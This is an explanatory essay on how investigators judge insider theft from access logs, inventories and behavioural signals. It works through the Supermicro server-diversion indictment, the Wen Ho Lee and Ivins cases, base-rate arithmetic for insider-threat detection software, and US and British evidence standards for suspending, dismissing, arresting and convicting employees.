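Equipment can also be missing when the inventory lists every item and an inspector finds something with the right label in every place. US prosecutors allege that this happened to servers made by Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, a Californian company. The charges are for exporting the servers to China without the licence that US law requires, not for theft, since a customer paid for them. The case is still relevant here because insiders allegedly deceived their own employer's auditors.

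In March 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment against the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, its Taiwan manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the final user. It then allegedly had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

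Supermicro's compliance staff grew suspicious as the orders increased. They put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the customer had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

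The group allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones, for the inspections. Some stood in a rented warehouse during a company audit in August 2025, and some of the same dummies allegedly reappeared for a US Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers before the December inspection.

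An auditor who compared those stickers with the sales list could have found every number present, but would have confirmed only where the stickers were. Switching the servers on and reading their electronic serial numbers would have been much harder to fake. Auditors would not need to do this for every machine. If only one server in ten was a dummy, a random sample of 22 would include at least one dummy about 90% of the time. With thousands of dummies, a few checks would probably have been enough, as long as the auditors chose the machines themselves.

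If a customer claims to be running its servers, investigators can also check its electricity use. Assuming a price of $300,000 each, $510 million would buy about 1,700 servers. A server with eight modern accelerators can draw around 10 kilowatts, so together they would use about 17 megawatts, before cooling. Faking a lease would not create that load on the power company's meter. The check would not help if the customer said the servers were in storage, where they would use no power.

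#### Where the case stands

| Defendant | Role | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw | Co-founder, board member and senior vice president | Pleaded not guilty; trial due in March 2027 |
| Chang | Manager in the Taiwan office | Has not appeared in court |
| Sun | Contractor and broker | Pleaded guilty to four counts; sentencing due in September 2027 |

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The four counts include conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea supports the prosecutors' account of his own part but does not prove what Liaw or Chang did, and both are presumed innocent.

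Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that the court postponed Liaw's November 2026 trial after his lawyer revealed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. The lawyer argued that the subpoena could produce documents useful to the defence.

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. In August it announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. Gerut notes that the company gave few details. An internal review in 2024 examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company was trying to evade the controls, though prosecutors say the diversion was already under way by then. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, Singapore's authorities are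 also investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, and on 13 November they complained of limited cooperation from Supermicro. The company disputes this.

### Testing the records before naming anyone

Ordinary checks could have detected most of these errors. The easiest is usually a physical recount. The people counting should record what they find without seeing the inventory, because people who have the list tend to look for the numbers they expect. They should include repair shelves and neighbouring rooms, and read electronic serial numbers where they can. If a number is still unaccounted for, investigators need proof that the item existed, because repeated recounts alone would never have resolved the Los Alamos case.

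An uncorrected computer clock can drift by a second or two a day, or about a minute in five weeks. Investigators can find out how far apart two clocks were on the night of the loss by comparing the times both systems recorded for the same event, such as a power cut or a fire alarm test. They should also check whether each log uses local or universal time. Where clocks go back from 2:00 to 1:00 a.m. in autumn, 1:30 happens twice that night. A log in local time may not show which 1:30 was recorded, so two people who entered an hour apart can seem to have arrived together.

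A second source needs to be independent of the first. Suppose two systems are each wrong once in a hundred cases. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. But if they copy their data from the same database, both may be wrong once in a hundred, and their agreement adds nothing. A Horizon printout and a Horizon screen could show the same false shortfall. Better evidence would have come from outside the system, for example from the branch that sent the cash or from the subpostmaster's bank account. It could have helped show whether the £24,000 had really gone and, if so, where.

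In the Google and Supermicro cases, a camera exposed what a badge reader or an inventory could not. This gives some support to people who trust matching records, but the cameras helped because they recorded something different from the door system or the stickers. More badge readers at Google would have produced more entries for the same borrowed card.

Investigators should also test whether anyone could have changed the log. They need a list of every account that could write to it, including supplier and administrator accounts, since many subpostmasters did not know that Fujitsu had such access. Even if the log is not tamper-evident, numbered entries can reveal a gap. Whoever collects the log should take the original export rather than a tidied spreadsheet, and record its digital fingerprint immediately. This helps protect the suspect from altered evidence, and it also helps the investigator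 answer a false claim of tampering.

The person under suspicion may be best placed to find the remaining errors in the records. An engineer may know that a server moved to another room in March, or that colleagues share her login on night shifts. To point this out, she needs to see the raw entries, because a summary may leave out the details that would help her. She also needs the system's fault reports and list of known bugs, which Misra's lawyers did not get.

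Companies have reasons to withhold full logs. The logs can expose other employees' movements and weaknesses in the site's defences, and a guilty person who sees them early could make up a story that fits. An employer can reduce much of this risk by first securing the evidence and taking the suspect's account, then giving the logs to her lawyer or an independent expert under a confidentiality agreement. If the employer still refuses to share them, nobody outside the company can check whether the records are right.

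## Whether the list is complete and whether odd behaviour singles anyone out

Even accurate records can point to the wrong person if investigators collect them from too few places. In the example of five people and a missing chip, investigators allowed a 20% chance that the door record had missed the thief or was wrong. Real investigators rarely estimate this chance, and they easily forget the people whose files they never requested. When their list is too long, many use behaviour such as late nights, large downloads or a grudge to choose among the names.

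### How an inquiry settled on Wen Ho Lee

In 1995 US officials came to believe that China had obtained classified information about the W-88, an American nuclear warhead. A panel of weapons experts concluded that the leak was real but limited. The Department of Energy, which owns the US nuclear weapons laboratories, then looked for the source. By May 1996 it had settled on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist at Los Alamos, and his wife Sylvia. *The Bellows Report* (2000) reviewed the investigation for the Justice Department and was written by a team led by the federal prosecutor Randy Bellows.

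The review's chapter on *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry* describes how two investigators, one from the department and one on loan from the FBI, built their list. They looked for people who had access to W-88 information and had also travelled to China or hosted Chinese visitors. At Los Alamos, seventy employees had been to China, and the investigators read the security files of those who also had access. The department's investigator then did much the same at Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California. The two shortlists had 32 people in total.

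W-88 information had also gone to other places, and the investigators knew about several of them.

| Place | What the inquiry did there |
|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Reviewed records for two weeks |
| Lawrence Livermore | Reviewed records for two weeks, then ruled the laboratory out because someone had misunderstood a question |
| Sandia, the laboratory that turned the design into a weapon | No review |
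| Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas | Considered a review but never visited |
| Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado | Found no records at the regional office and stopped |
| Energy Department headquarters | Made no inquiries, to keep the investigation secret |
| Agencies and facilities outside the department | Gave the FBI no list of them |

Secrecy also kept the investigators from consulting most of the weapons scientists, who could have explained how widely design information circulated. Will Lueckenhoff, an FBI supervisor who later read the department's report, called it "a piece of junk" and thought there could easily be 300 suspects. If all 300 were equally likely to be the source, the chance that the source was among the 32 was about 11%. The true figure was probably higher, because a trip to China gave a spy an opportunity to hand over secrets, though a spy could also have met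 a contact elsewhere.

The list could also include people who had never seen W-88 information, because the inquiry assumed that anyone with the right clearance in the right division had seen it. An early draft named a third suspect who, it later emerged, had never accepted the clearance. The department dropped this person from the final version before anyone knew that, and gave no reason. Bellows's team suspected that the department wanted the case against the Lees to look stronger.

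The department also cut the FBI agent's plan for further work at six sites and changed the report's status from "pending" to "closed". A reader at the FBI could therefore think the department had followed up every lead. On 30 May 1996, two days after the date on the report, the FBI opened a full investigation of the Lees and nobody else.

There were good reasons to look at Lee. He had visited China twice and met nuclear scientists there, his wife often hosted Chinese delegations, and the FBI had investigated him in the early 1980s. The Department of Justice reviewers thought he belonged on a list of suspects, but not as the only name. His name had come up in June 1995, before the inquiry began, and several people mentioned him again over the next eight months. The reviewers traced these mentions to his involvement with the subject of an earlier FBI case and to a preliminary inquiry into Lee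 that was already open. Because the mentions shared these origins, they were not independent reasons to suspect him.

### What Lee admitted, and the judge's apology

The FBI could have searched Lee's computer files at any time from 1996 to 1998, according to the Department of Justice's executive summary. It did not search his office until March 1999, after he signed a consent form. Investigators then learned that he had spent years moving nuclear weapons files to an unclassified network and copying them onto portable tapes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) puts the total at more than 800 megabytes, or over 400,000 pages. FBI director Louis Freeh said in a *Statement for the Record* that Lee had overridden safeguards against accidental copying and spent nearly 40 hours on the downloads.

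Lee made one of the most serious copies in 1997, while under investigation. The FBI had at first wanted him to keep his access to secrets so that he would not realise he was a suspect. In August 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told the Energy Department to stop taking the investigation into account when deciding on Lee's access, but the department did not change it until December 1998.

The downloads had no known connection with the W-88 leak. The Los Angeles Times' *Lack of Evidence Led to Wider China Spy Inquiry* reports that the FBI widened its search after finding no evidence that linked Lee to the leak. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. So the tapes do not show that the original list was right. If agents had searched the offices of all 32 people as thoroughly, they might have found other breaches of the rules.

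Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts in December 1999, and a judge held him without bail, mostly in solitary confinement. On 13 September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000), he admitted that in 1994 he had used an unsecured computer to copy a national defence file onto a tape, and had kept the tape outside the secure area although he knew this was forbidden. He also swore that he had never intended to pass the tapes to anyone. Prosecutors dropped the other 58 counts, and the judge sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served and released him.

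Judge James Parker said that nobody had really disputed the copying, only the reason for it. He called the crime serious and the 278 days not unjust. But he said the government had led him astray in persuading him to deny bail, and told Lee: "I sincerely apologize to you, Dr. Lee, for the unfair manner you were held". At a Department of Justice press briefing, Attorney General Janet Reno said she regretted that the judge felt this way but that she had acted on the evidence and the law. The Senate Judiciary Committee report criticises both sides: it describes Lee as having repeatedly lied to investigators, and raises the question of whether the government used harsh conditions to force a confession.

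### The hard drives behind the photocopier

While Lee was in jail, two hard drives disappeared from the division where he had worked. Each was about the size of a pack of cards and held data for the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, whose members disable nuclear devices. On 7 May 2000, with a wildfire approaching, two team members went to the vault to move the drives to safety and could not find them. The two did not tell their superiors for 24 days.

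Investigators had a much shorter list this time. According to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, 26 people could enter the vault freely and take the drives without leaving any written record. About half of them, including the vault's custodian, did not belong to the team. Route Fifty's *Disk drives found, but Los Alamos questions linger* (2000) puts the number with free access at 28 and adds that another 57 could enter with an escort.

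The period in which the drives could have been taken kept growing. Officials first said that an inventory had found them in place on 7 April, but by late June the FBI thought that someone had removed them in March. Former senator Howard Baker and former congressman Lee Hamilton, who reviewed the incident for the president, estimated in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000) that the drives had been missing for at least six weeks and quite possibly five months. With no log of visits, investigators could not check who had entered the vault in the extra months.

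On 16 June someone found the drives behind a photocopier, in a room down the hall that staff had searched repeatedly. An official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier* thought that whoever had them was afraid to come forward and had dropped them there. But the newspaper's *Los Alamos Lab Probe Focuses on 3 Scientists* (2000) reported that dust on the cases suggested they had lain there for days or weeks. Officials could not say for certain that anyone had looked behind the copier. The FBI also investigated the scientist who reported finding the drives.

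Agents took fingerprints and gave lie-detector tests. They concentrated on three scientists who had helped write the data on the drives. All three had given conflicting answers, and officials said their test results indicated deception. The working theory was that one of them had mislaid the drives and asked the others to help hide the loss.

The theory was plausible, but agents could not prove it. Richardson (2000), in *Prepared Statement of Secretary of Energy Bill Richardson*, suggested that somebody might have made a mistake and been terrified to admit it. That person could have shown the same signs of deception as a spy. An innocent colleague might have been nearly as frightened, because one scientist from the division was already in jail. When most of the people on a list have reason to be nervous, nervousness is weak evidence of which of them took the item.

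Nextgov's *FBI ends Los Alamos investigation* (2001) reports that the FBI closed the case in January 2001 without determining who had moved the drives. It found no evidence that outsiders were involved, and prosecutors charged nobody. The University of California, which ran the laboratory, said it had taken action over the incident but would not say what or against whom. Investigators had nearly 60 agents, a list of 26 names and the recovered drives, but they could not identify who was responsible because nobody had recorded who took what out of the vault.

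### How software scores behaviour

The agents at Los Alamos studied behaviour only after the loss. Many employers now use software that continuously checks for unusual behaviour. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) describes a fairly typical design, which its developers tested in a simulation.

The software first estimates what is normal for each person by keeping a running average of log-ins, downloads and similar activity, in which recent days count most. Suppose an engineer usually downloads 2 gigabytes a day, and each new day counts for one-tenth of the updated average. If she downloads 40 gigabytes on Tuesday, that is 20 times her average and sets off an alert. Her average then rises to 5.8 gigabytes (nine-tenths of 2 plus one-tenth of 40), so another 40 gigabytes on Wednesday is only about seven times her average.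 If she has moved to a project with larger files, the alerts soon stop.

A second method, called an isolation forest, uses several measurements together. It splits past records at random, for example into log-ins before and after 9 p.m., then into downloads above and below 10 gigabytes. An ordinary evening's work resembles many others, so separating it from them takes many splits. A very unusual evening is separated after a few splits and gets a high score.

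The software then compares each person with colleagues in the same role and lowers the score for activity that follows a regular pattern. An administrator who copies a large backup every Sunday night should therefore not set off an alarm.

Some employers also feed personnel records into the software, so that a resignation raises a person's score. A resignation can be relevant, since Zhang and Yeh both took material around the time they resigned. But honest people also behave differently when they resign. They stay late to finish their work, copy files for a successor and save family photographs from a work laptop. If the software gives three points each for the resignation, the late nights and the downloads, it counts one innocent event three times.

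### One thief among 2,000 employees

Suppose one of a company's 2,000 employees is a thief. The company searches everyone's records for a pattern that 1% of innocent staff show in the period examined, and that the thief has an 80% chance of showing. The search will flag about 20 innocent people, so the chance that any one flagged person is the thief is about 4% (0.8 divided by 20.8). There is also a 20% chance that the search will miss the thief.

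As with the medical test described earlier, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the 80%.

| Innocent staff who show the pattern | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is the thief |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 20 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 29% |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 80% |

Even a perfect detection rate would raise the 4% only to about 5%. If the company has no thief, which it usually cannot know in advance, everyone the search flags is innocent.

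A reliable access list helps a great deal. If only 20 people could have copied the model, and the thief is certainly one of them, a person who shows the 1% pattern has an 81% chance of being the thief. If there is an even chance that the thief is not on the list, the figure falls to 67%. Investigators who asked only about people at Los Alamos and Livermore, as the Lee inquiry did, would have had no way of noticing that difference.

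Stefan Axelsson, a computer security researcher, described this problem for intrusion alarms in a 2000 paper. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), which cites that paper, describes how security teams then write exceptions to silence false alarms, and how those exceptions pile up and stay in place. An exception that stops alarms about honest staff working at night may also hide a dishonest colleague who works the same hours.

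### What recent studies report

Researchers rarely get real records of insider theft, so they usually invent the data. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested language models on the records of a synthetic company. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both scored 0.80 on F1, a measure that combines the share of threats a system finds with the share of its alarms that are right. But DeepSeek's false-alarm rate on normal activity was 2.1%, while Llama's was 81.3%. DeepSeek referred three people for investigation, and Llama referred 41.

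*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) also used synthetic logs, 381 normal and four from an insider. Both models tested found all four insider logs, but one had a false-alarm rate of just over 10%, or roughly 40 false alarms for four correct ones. As the paper points out, a model that called every log normal would have been almost perfectly accurate (99%), even though it would have missed all four insider logs.

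In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threat Detection* (2025), a detector caught every malicious session, and 54% of its alarms were right. That figure is much higher than 4% largely because of the test data. The detector was 95.7% accurate and missed nothing, so the other 4.3% of sessions were false alarms. For 54% of its alarms to be right, about 5% of all sessions must have been malicious. With the same false-alarm rate and one malicious session in 2,000, only about 1% of the alarms would be right.

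*ADR* (2026) reports figures from a real company, though its system watches AI agents, not staff. Of the sessions the system sent to human reviewers, 34% were real problems, 17% were real but harmless, and 49% were false alarms. Many of the harmless ones came from security staff whose job was to attack the company's own systems. The system's task was also easier than finding thieves, because its most frequent real finding was an exposed password or key, a fairly common mistake.

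*Rising From the Ashes* (2026) explains that such systems still produce more false alarms than analysts can review because telling theft from unusual but honest work requires knowing the person's role, their current task, the data involved and how the organisation works. The paper suggests that AI agents could supply this context. They may well cut false alarms, but to reach the last row of the table they would have to wrongly flag only one innocent employee in 10,000.

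### Bruce Ivins's night hours

Investigators relied on a suspect's unusual hours in the case of the anthrax letters posted in the autumn of 2001, which killed five people and made 17 ill. In February 2010 the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation* named as the sole culprit Bruce Ivins, who had been an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He had killed himself in July 2008, when prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

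Ivins was the custodian of a flask of spores that shared genetic mutations with those in the letters. More than a hundred people had access to spores from it. Door records, charted in the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Documents*, showed that he spent far more time than usual in a secure laboratory suite at night in the weeks around the two mailings, often alone. Agents also alleged that he had submitted misleading samples, and said he was under pressure at work over an anthrax vaccine.

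When agents asked about the nights, he said he had gone to the laboratory to get away from problems at home. They considered this explanation inadequate and thought his recorded experiments did not account for the time. But if he went there to be alone, he had no reason to write anything in a notebook. The door record could not show whether he was drying spores or avoiding his family.

To judge how unusual the hours were, investigators would need to compare them with Ivins's late work elsewhere in the building and with his colleagues' hours in the same weeks. The attacks of 11 September, a week before the first letters were postmarked, could have changed the routine of anyone who worked on biological weapons. Suppose 100 people had access and 5% of the innocent ones would have had a similar unexplained rise. About five innocent people would then fit the pattern, and someone who fit it would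 have about a 17% chance of being the culprit. If only 1% would have had such a rise, the chance would be about 50%. The hours were a good reason to question Ivins closely, but the case against him also depended on the evidence from the flask.

In 2011 a National Academies committee reviewed the science and found that it could not, alone, establish where the spores in the letters had come from, and that the link to the flask was weaker than the Justice Department had stated. The committee also thought the department had overstated the genetic evidence that one disputed sample from Ivins had not come from the flask. It did not assess the night hours or decide whether Ivins was guilty.

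This affects the night hours too, because the flask determined who was on the list. If the spores could have come from another source, investigators would have to add the people who had access to that source and examine their hours. In a February 2011 response, the FBI and the Justice Department maintained that the case had never depended on science alone.

Evidence about behaviour had already misled investigators once. For years the FBI and the press had focused on Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked at the same laboratory. In 2008 the government agreed to a settlement with him worth about $5.8 million, and the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) includes a section on his elimination as a suspect. Prosecutors cleared him partly because laboratory access records indicated that he had not had access to the flask. In one round of FBI interviews, colleagues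 described Ivins as odd but competent, and none had noticed him doing anything unusual.

### Staff performance reviews, grievances and nationality

The Energy Department's report on the Lees listed employment problems, divorces, security infractions and failed polygraphs beside the names of other employees. Many people's files contain something like this. To learn whether it means anything, an investigator would need to know how often it appears in the files of people who are not under suspicion, and the Department of Justice review describes no such comparison.

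Grievances have somewhat better support as a warning sign of sabotage. A 2005 study of 49 computer sabotage cases by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University found that most of the insiders had held a work-related grievance beforehand. But the study included only known saboteurs. Suppose 80% of saboteurs and 30% of honest staff have a grievance. In a company of 2,000 with one saboteur, about 600 innocent people would have a grievance, and the chance that any one aggrieved employee was the saboteur would be about 0.13%.

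A grievance is more useful when investigators can connect it to a particular act. For example, the resentment ByteDance attributed to Tian fits his own account of stopping another intern's programs. But his former colleagues say the login record and the scripts led them to him.

Staff performance reviews are even weaker evidence. A review gives the opinion of a manager, who may be in a dispute with the employee or also be on the access list. A review written after the loss may also reflect the suspicion it seems to support. A poor review can suggest a motive, for example if someone copied a model the day after losing a promotion. But a good review doesn't clear an employee. Yeh had become a senior engineer at Nanya before he filmed its documents.

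Treating nationality and ethnic origin as grounds for suspicion has done more harm. An Energy Department plan from June 1995 proposed starting the W-88 inquiry with US citizens "of Chinese heritage", on the grounds that China preferred to recruit them. Robert Vrooman, the former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, later said that investigators had singled Lee out for his ethnicity. Bellows's team rejected that claim after finding that nobody had carried out the proposal, that investigators had reviewed the files of everyone who met the criteria, and that specific contacts had drawn attention to Lee. The Senate report also calls the allegation unfounded.

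The team also pointed out that, of the 20 Livermore employees on the list, nine were born in the United States and eight in China, Taiwan or Hong Kong. This is weak evidence in either direction, because a search for people who have travelled to China will pick out many with family there, whatever the investigators intend.

The 1995 proposal would have been a poor method even if its premise were true. Suppose 400 of 2,000 employees have Chinese heritage, and there is a 60% chance that the spy is one of them. Each of the 400 then has a 0.15% chance of being the spy. Investigators who looked only at this group would have a 40% chance of missing the spy, and would put at least 399 innocent people under suspicion. In February 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, after critics said it treated people with ties to China as suspects.

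Suspicion of this kind also makes later investigations harder. Baker and Hamilton described a "devastating effect" on morale and productivity at Los Alamos after the drives went missing. They found that relations between staff and the people who checked security had worsened after the Lee affair, and that fear of prosecution was making employees less candid. They recommended ending the laboratory's "zero tolerance" policy on information security so that people could report mistakes without fear of excessive punishment. The two team members said nothing about the missing drives for 24 days in May 2000, when colleagues would have best remembered who had last used them. Nobody has established that fear was the reason.

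## How much evidence each step against an employee requires

Whether the records are good enough depends on what the employer or the state plans to do next. A security manager may be right to suspend an account immediately on evidence that no jury should convict on. People who trust matching records and people who doubt access lists often have different decisions in mind.

The table lists the usual steps. Unless it mentions Britain, the rules are those for private employers and courts in the United States.

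| Step | Who decides | What they need | Is a place on the access list enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Employer | No legal minimum | Yes |
| Lie-detector test | Employer | Reasonable suspicion of that employee | No, unless nobody else had access |
| Suspended access | Employer | Usually no legal minimum; in Britain, a reasonable cause | Usually |
| Dismissal | Employer | Often no reason at all; in Britain, a reasonable belief after a fair investigation | In Britain, rarely |
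| Civil judgment | Judge or jury | Proof that the claim is more likely true than not | Hardly ever |
| Arrest | Police, with a judge's review | Probable cause | Rarely |
| Conviction | Jury, or a judge alone | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | No |

Steps lower in the table do not always require more evidence. For example, police can arrest someone on less evidence than an employer needs to win a lawsuit, because an arrest only starts a court case.

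### Interviews, lie detectors and suspended access

An employer needs no particular evidence to ask an employee what happened. If a chip is missing and 40 people could have taken it, the employer may question all 40 without singling anyone out. In a unionised US workplace, an employee who reasonably expects the interview to lead to discipline can ask for a union representative.

Lie-detector tests are much more restricted. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private US employers from using the polygraph, a machine that records breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning. It makes an exception for investigations of a specific loss, such as a theft or industrial espionage, but only if the employee had access to the missing property and the employer reasonably suspects that the employee was involved. The employer must explain the basis for this suspicion in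 writing at least 48 hours before the test, not counting weekends and holidays.

Under a Labor Department regulation, 29 CFR 801.12, reasonable suspicion requires an observable fact that points to a particular employee. Access alone does not count. In the department's example, an employee is allowed to open a jeweller's safe from nine o'clock. If someone sees her open it at half past seven and a jewel is missing, the early visit can justify a polygraph test. If her manager had asked her to fetch the jewel at that hour, and she reported it missing, her access would not be enough. Her access could be enough if only she knew the combination and the employer had ruled out other explanations, such as a break-in.

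By this test, Zhang's visit to Apple's laboratory on a Saturday evening during paternity leave would probably have justified a polygraph test. A technician's scheduled visit to replace a fan would not. If a door record lists five people, the employer cannot test all five on that basis alone.

The employer also cannot dismiss someone just for failing or refusing the test. It needs other evidence, although the facts that justified the test may be enough. This rule is sensible because lie detectors make many mistakes. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. If the polygraph were set to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people would also fail.

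Suspending someone's access requires less evidence because the employer can reverse it. US employers rarely need to justify it in court. In Britain, the Court of Appeal decided in *Agoreyo v London Borough of Lambeth* (2019) that an employer needs reasonable and proper cause for a suspension but does not have to show it was necessary. An employer with a short access list can suspend everyone on it for a day or two while it checks the equipment.

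However, a suspension warns the suspect. Courthouse News' *Man Accused of Helping Saudi Arabia Spy on Twitter Critics* reports that Twitter managers confronted an employee, Ali Alzabarah, on 2 December 2015 about looking at users' private data, and put him on leave. According to the indictment, he then fled to Saudi Arabia and began working on social media projects for its government. Twitter had good reason to cut off his access, but doing so openly gave him time to leave before prosecutors could charge him.

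### Dismissal and security clearances

In every US state except Montana, employment is "at will" by default. An employer can dismiss someone on weak evidence, or for no reason, but not for an illegal reason such as race or retaliation for protected whistleblowing. The quality of the evidence matters mainly when a contract allows dismissal only for good cause, or when the employee claims the stated reason hides an illegal one.

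The California Supreme Court set the test for such contracts in *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998). An insurance broker had dismissed a senior executive, Cotran, after two colleagues accused him of sexual harassment. The trial judge asked jurors to decide whether he had done it, and they awarded him $1.78 million. The Supreme Court overturned the award because the jury should have decided whether the employer had reached an honest and reasonable conclusion after an appropriate investigation, which had to include telling Cotran about the allegations and letting him respond. An employer that meets this test when it dismisses someone for theft can therefore win the case even if the employee did not steal anything.

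British law is similar but covers far more people. It protects most employees with two years' service from unfair dismissal, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027. In *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), a shop had dismissed an employee after a colleague implicated her in dishonest staff purchases. The Employment Appeal Tribunal asked whether the employer genuinely believed she was guilty, had reasonable grounds for that belief, and had investigated as much as was reasonable. This test leaves employers considerable freedom. In *Sainsbury's v Hitt* (2002), managers found missing razor blades in a worker's locker, and he said somebody must have planted them. The Court of Appeal upheld his dismissal because a reasonable employer could have considered the investigation sufficient, even if a tribunal would have done more.

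British law allows some dismissals based on access. In *Parr v Whitbread* (1990), £4,600 disappeared from a wine shop, and four employees had an equal opportunity to take it. The company could not work out who was responsible, so it dismissed all four. The tribunal accepted this, provided that the employer had investigated properly, had reasonably identified everyone who could have done it, and could not reasonably narrow the list further.

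If only one of the four was a thief, the company dismissed three innocent people. With only a 25% chance that any one of them was guilty, it could not have won a lawsuit for the money against any of them. Dismissing all four is hard to defend as a way of finding the thief, and the best argument for it is that a small shop cannot keep trusting people with its safe when one of them is stealing. A data centre has less reason to do the same, because it can usually change the locks or move staff to other work. It would also struggle to show that its list of suspects was complete, given visitors, shared badges and unlogged doors.

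Doubt counts against an employee who needs a US security clearance. Officials grant one only if it is clearly consistent with national security, and their guidelines tell them to resolve any doubt in favour of security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears appeals against federal dismissals could not review the substance of such a decision. The Court described the decision as a prediction about future risk, not a finding that the person had done wrong, though the person may still lose their job over it. Some companies with secret research may adopt a similar rule for access to model weights, but they could move an employee they had doubts about to other work instead of dismissing them.

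### Civil suits, arrests and convictions

A company that sues an employee must normally prove its claim on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that the claim is more likely true than not. The House of Lords held in *In re B* (2008) that serious accusations do not need stronger proof, rejecting earlier suggestions by British judges that they did. A judge may still consider a serious accusation less likely at the outset if few people do such things. The company must also prove its losses. Admitted wrongdoing does not guarantee damages, as ByteDance found when the first court rejected its main claim against Tian, its former intern.

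US police need probable cause to arrest someone, which means facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed a crime. The Supreme Court has refused to define the standard as a percentage. Two of the Court's decisions suggest how the standard might apply to an access list.

In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police stopped a car and found $763 in the glove compartment and five bags of cocaine behind the back armrest. None of the three men inside would say who owned the drugs, so an officer arrested them all. Pringle, who had been in the front passenger seat, later confessed and said the other two had not known about the drugs. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld his arrest, reasoning that people who share a small car with drugs and cash are often in business together. Police released the other two men. If Pringle's account was true, the officer had lawfully arrested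 two innocent people along with him.

*Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979) reached the opposite result. Police had a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender, but they also searched the customers and found heroin on one of them, Ventura Ybarra. The court ruled the search unlawful because the police had no reason to suspect him except that he was there.

Five technicians who entered a machine room at different times over a weekend are more like the tavern's customers than the men in the car. They were there because they work there, and nothing suggests that they acted together. But if police stopped a van carrying three of them and the missing server, *Pringle* would support arresting all three.

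Conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which courts also decline to express as a number. The law professor C. M. A. McCauliff asked US judges for figures in a survey published in 1982. On average they put reasonable doubt at about 90% certainty and probable cause at about 45%.

In the earlier example of a missing chip, each of the five people on the door record started with a 16% probability of being the thief, which by these figures was enough to interview them and suspend their access. Footage of the bulky bag raised the probability that the technician was the thief to 66%, perhaps enough to arrest him and, in theory, to win a civil case. Only the sale of a matching chip raised it above 90%. The philosophers discussed earlier would still want a probability that high to come from evidence about him rather than about people like him.

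### The OpenAI recorder case

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, has been dismissed from his job, arrested and indicted, and the decision-makers had different evidence at each step. He has pleaded not guilty to secretly intercepting conversations. The account below consists of allegations, except where it describes court rulings.

#### What linked him to the device

OpenAI had no camera in the executive conference room when someone plugged a recorder into the back of the room's television, so no footage shows who did it. Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, describes the FBI's other evidence, including footage from elsewhere in the building that placed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September. One of those days was 28 September, when someone compiled the recorder's software and Alfozan was near the room from 2:18 to 6:30 p.m.

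He had no authority to enter the room, but walking past it is weak evidence unless investigators know how often other people do. About six weeks before the device appeared, he had asked an internal OpenAI assistant which rooms held six or more people and where company leaders met outside partners. Someone planning an ordinary meeting might ask the same things.

A chatbot account linked to his wife provides a much closer connection. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used it to ask for help building a continuous audio recorder, encrypting its memory card and adding a way to listen live. According to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026), the prompts of 27 and 28 September included the recorder's MAC address, a number that identifies a device on a network. Prosecutors have not charged his wife.

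Staff did not find the recorder until 30 September, so whoever wrote the prompts already had that device's number. This is much like finding a missing chip's serial number in a suspect's messages. The number links the account to the recorder but does not show who was typing. Gioino reports that the account referred to Alfozan's own chatbot account and shared identifiers and internet addresses with it. A shared internet address proves little about a married couple, who would normally use the same home connection.

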